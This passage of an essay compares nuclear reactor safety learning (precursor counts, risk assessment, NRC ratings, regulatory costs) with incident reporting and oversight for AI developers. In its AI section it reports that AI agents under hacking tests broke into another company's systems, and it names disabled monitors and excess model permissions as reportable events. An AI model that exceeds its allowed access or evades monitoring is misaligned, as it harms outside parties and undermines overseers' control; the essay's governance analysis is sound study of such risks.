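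Near misses also provide a way to check PRA without waiting for an accident. Of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010, 30% followed a path that the plant's own PRA had not included. This is direct evidence of the missing branches that worried critics of PRA.

Bridge engineers have less data to learn from, because reporting even a bridge failure is voluntary for US states and nobody scores how close a bridge came to collapse.

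### Evidence that operators learned

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, looked for learning in the worldwide record. They measured experience by N, the number of reactor-years that all power reactors had run, and after the early years their model for the yearly rate of accidents and incidents per reactor is close to

e(N) = α exp(−βN).

The parameter β measures how quickly the rate of events falls with each reactor-year of experience, and would be zero if operators had learned nothing. For a list of more than 90 events, mostly ones that cost lives or at least $50,000 in damage, the estimated β was 5.4 in 100,000, which was statistically significant. The rate fell from 0.010 events per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. At that β, the rate halves every 13,000 reactor-years, or about every 29 years with the world's roughly 440 reactors. This estimate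 is very uncertain, and the halving time could be anything from about 15 to 160 years.

A fall by a factor of 2.5 is modest when experience grew more than 150-fold, and the result depends on which list of events is used. Rose and Sweeting repeated the analysis with 16 events from another list, compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper, and found no sign of learning. But with so few events, they could easily have missed a fall as large as the one in the longer list.

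The longer list includes 54 US events, while the rate in other countries would predict about 15. US reactors may have had more accidents, or US authorities may have published more. Wheatley and colleagues, who compiled about 900 events, consider their database much better than an earlier version of this list. If reporting improved over the years, the true accident rate fell faster than the recorded one.

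Even a definite fall would not show what caused it. Experience grew while rules became stricter, equipment improved and the use of PRA increased, and N rises every year whatever the reason for the improvement. Comparing countries that changed their rules at different times could help separate the causes, but differences in reporting would make this hard.

The NRC put 90 of 95 US reactors in the best of five performance categories for 2025 and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* gives the name of the top category as "Licensee Response" and the bottom one as "Unacceptable Performance". A reactor in the bottom category has to shut down. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, which covers events significant to public safety, lists none at commercial nuclear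 plants for the 2025 fiscal year.

These ratings are only as reliable as the inspections behind them. The NRC gave itself a red mark on completing its routine inspections in 2025, and another on issuing inspection reports. It blamed that year's government shutdown and does not expect the problem to continue. Nearly every plant is also in the top category, so the rating is little help in finding the next plant with a problem like Davis-Besse's.

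### The cost of rules

Critics of nuclear regulation blame it for much of the rise in US construction costs after Three Mile Island, when new requirements forced owners to redesign half-built plants. Interest rates, wages and poor project management also raised costs, so the share due to regulation is disputed. Wheatley and colleagues mention "regulatory ratcheting", in which rules tighten after each event and seldom loosen, as one reason events with little effect on safety can be very expensive.

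A cost-benefit calculation can show whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a modification would lower a reactor's core damage frequency from 5 to 4 in 100,000 per year for its remaining 30 years. It would prevent 0.0003 accidents on average. If an accident cost $200 billion, the modification would be worth up to $60 million, before discounting future benefits. If the PRA overstated the improvement tenfold, it would be worth only $6 million.

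In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which argues that the NRC has guarded against remote risks with too little regard for the cost. The order requires the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. The proposed changes to 50.59 described in the previous section are part of this revision. During the 2025 government shutdown, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued work on the order and on activities critical to health and safety, according to a notice on the NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025).

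The accident record will not show for a very long time whether looser rules are safe. At 5 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, 95 reactors would have one about every 210 years. If the looser rules doubled the risk, the chance of a decade without an accident would only fall from 95% to 91%. Counting precursors would reveal the change much sooner. If their rate also doubled, the expected number over two years would rise from 15 to 30, which is too large an increase to be chance. This works only if owners keep reporting the same kinds of events, because if the looser rules also cut reporting, the count could fall while the risk rose.

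### Reporting, investigations and pauses in AI

AI developers have some of the same duties as reactor owners, and most of these duties are new. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From January 2027, a New York law will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

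The EU defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss can therefore go unreported. None of the ten US reactor precursors of 2024 damaged a core, so a rule that covered only actual harm would have excluded the events the NRC considers most useful.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident. The outside groups needed OpenAI's cooperation to study what had happened inside the company, whereas the NTSB can demand evidence after a ship hits a bridge.

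OpenAI tightened its controls on internal work with its newest model, paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a wider pause covering most training, testing and use of software tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These steps are substantial, but the company chose them itself and will judge when the safeguards are good enough. The second incident suggests the first round of changes was incomplete, as with the steam-driven pump that staff repaired three times without finding the cause.

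The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose AI model or have it withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see near misses that never reach the public and, if they are free to do so, report them.

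### Arguments over the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. A smaller, newer group covers domestic safety rules, the topic closest to reactor engineering.

Supporters of the comparison between nuclear technology and AI note that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a very large scale. For domestic safety, some propose that developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed. Others recommend a single regulator with technical expertise, or liability rules like those for reactors, which hold the operator liable, cap that liability and require insurance. One work recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report,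 as the NRC's screening criteria do for reactors. An AI developer's list might include any case in which a monitor was switched off or a model had more permissions than its operators intended.

Opponents say AI differs too much for these lessons to apply. It has uses throughout the economy, and software is harder to track than uranium. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led early nuclear research. AI also changes faster than institutions can respond, and people agree much less about its dangers than they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

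These objections apply more strongly to some proposals than to others. The difficulty of tracking software is a serious problem for an international inspectorate that has to find hidden projects, but it matters much less for a rule that a known company must report its own near misses. Disagreement about catastrophic risk is also a weak reason to reject incident reports, since the reports could help settle the disagreement.

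Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This argument supports studying nuclear history, but only weakly supports adopting any particular nuclear rule. The review also included only works that used a nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. Writers who think the comparison is useless had little reason to produce such works, so the optimism Hatz finds about domestic safety rules is partly a result of the selection.

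Competition is another obstacle. AI companies compete with one another, and a detailed report of a near miss could show rivals what an unreleased model can do. Two reactor owners in different states seldom compete for customers, and an accident at one can turn the public against both. One work in the review, on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

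### Few operators, slow change, physical models and strong regulators

The nuclear industry's system for learning from accidents developed under conditions that AI only partly shares. Few companies operate reactors, and only a handful can train the most advanced AI models, so it is practical to send every developer the same warning. Far more organisations use the models, and a hospital or a small software company may have nobody whose job is to read incident reports. This weakens monitoring most, because many failures appear only in use. But if thousands of customers use one model, its developer can correct a fault for all of them at once, whereas reactor owners had to replace or modify their relief valves plant by plant.

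Monitoring and adaptation are easier when a system changes slowly. A reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, so a near miss from 1977 was still relevant in 1979, and the NRC can combine ten years of precursors. If an AI developer has four reportable incidents a year and replaces its model every six months, each model will produce about two incidents, too few to estimate a rate. Lessons about particular answers may not apply to the next model, but lessons about permissions, monitoring and who can stop a test should last longer because they concern the arrangements around the model.

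Prevention relies most on physical models. Engineers can calculate a beam's margin or the flow through a stuck valve, and a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) built on such calculations lets the NRC compare the risk from a transformer fire with the risk from a broken pump. Nobody can yet give an AI near miss a credible numerical risk score, such as 4 in a million. Investigators could still rank incidents by how many safeguards failed and how many remained. If three of four safeguards failed in one incident and one of four in another, the first deserves more attention, unless the three that failed were near copies of each other.

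A strong regulator matters most for adaptation, when safety requires an owner to stop something that makes money. Owners can design carefully and share reports without one, as they did when they founded their own institute in 1979, but they have a financial reason to avoid closing a plant. Davis-Besse kept running into 2002 because its owner wanted to delay a shutdown and the NRC agreed, although the agency had the power to refuse.
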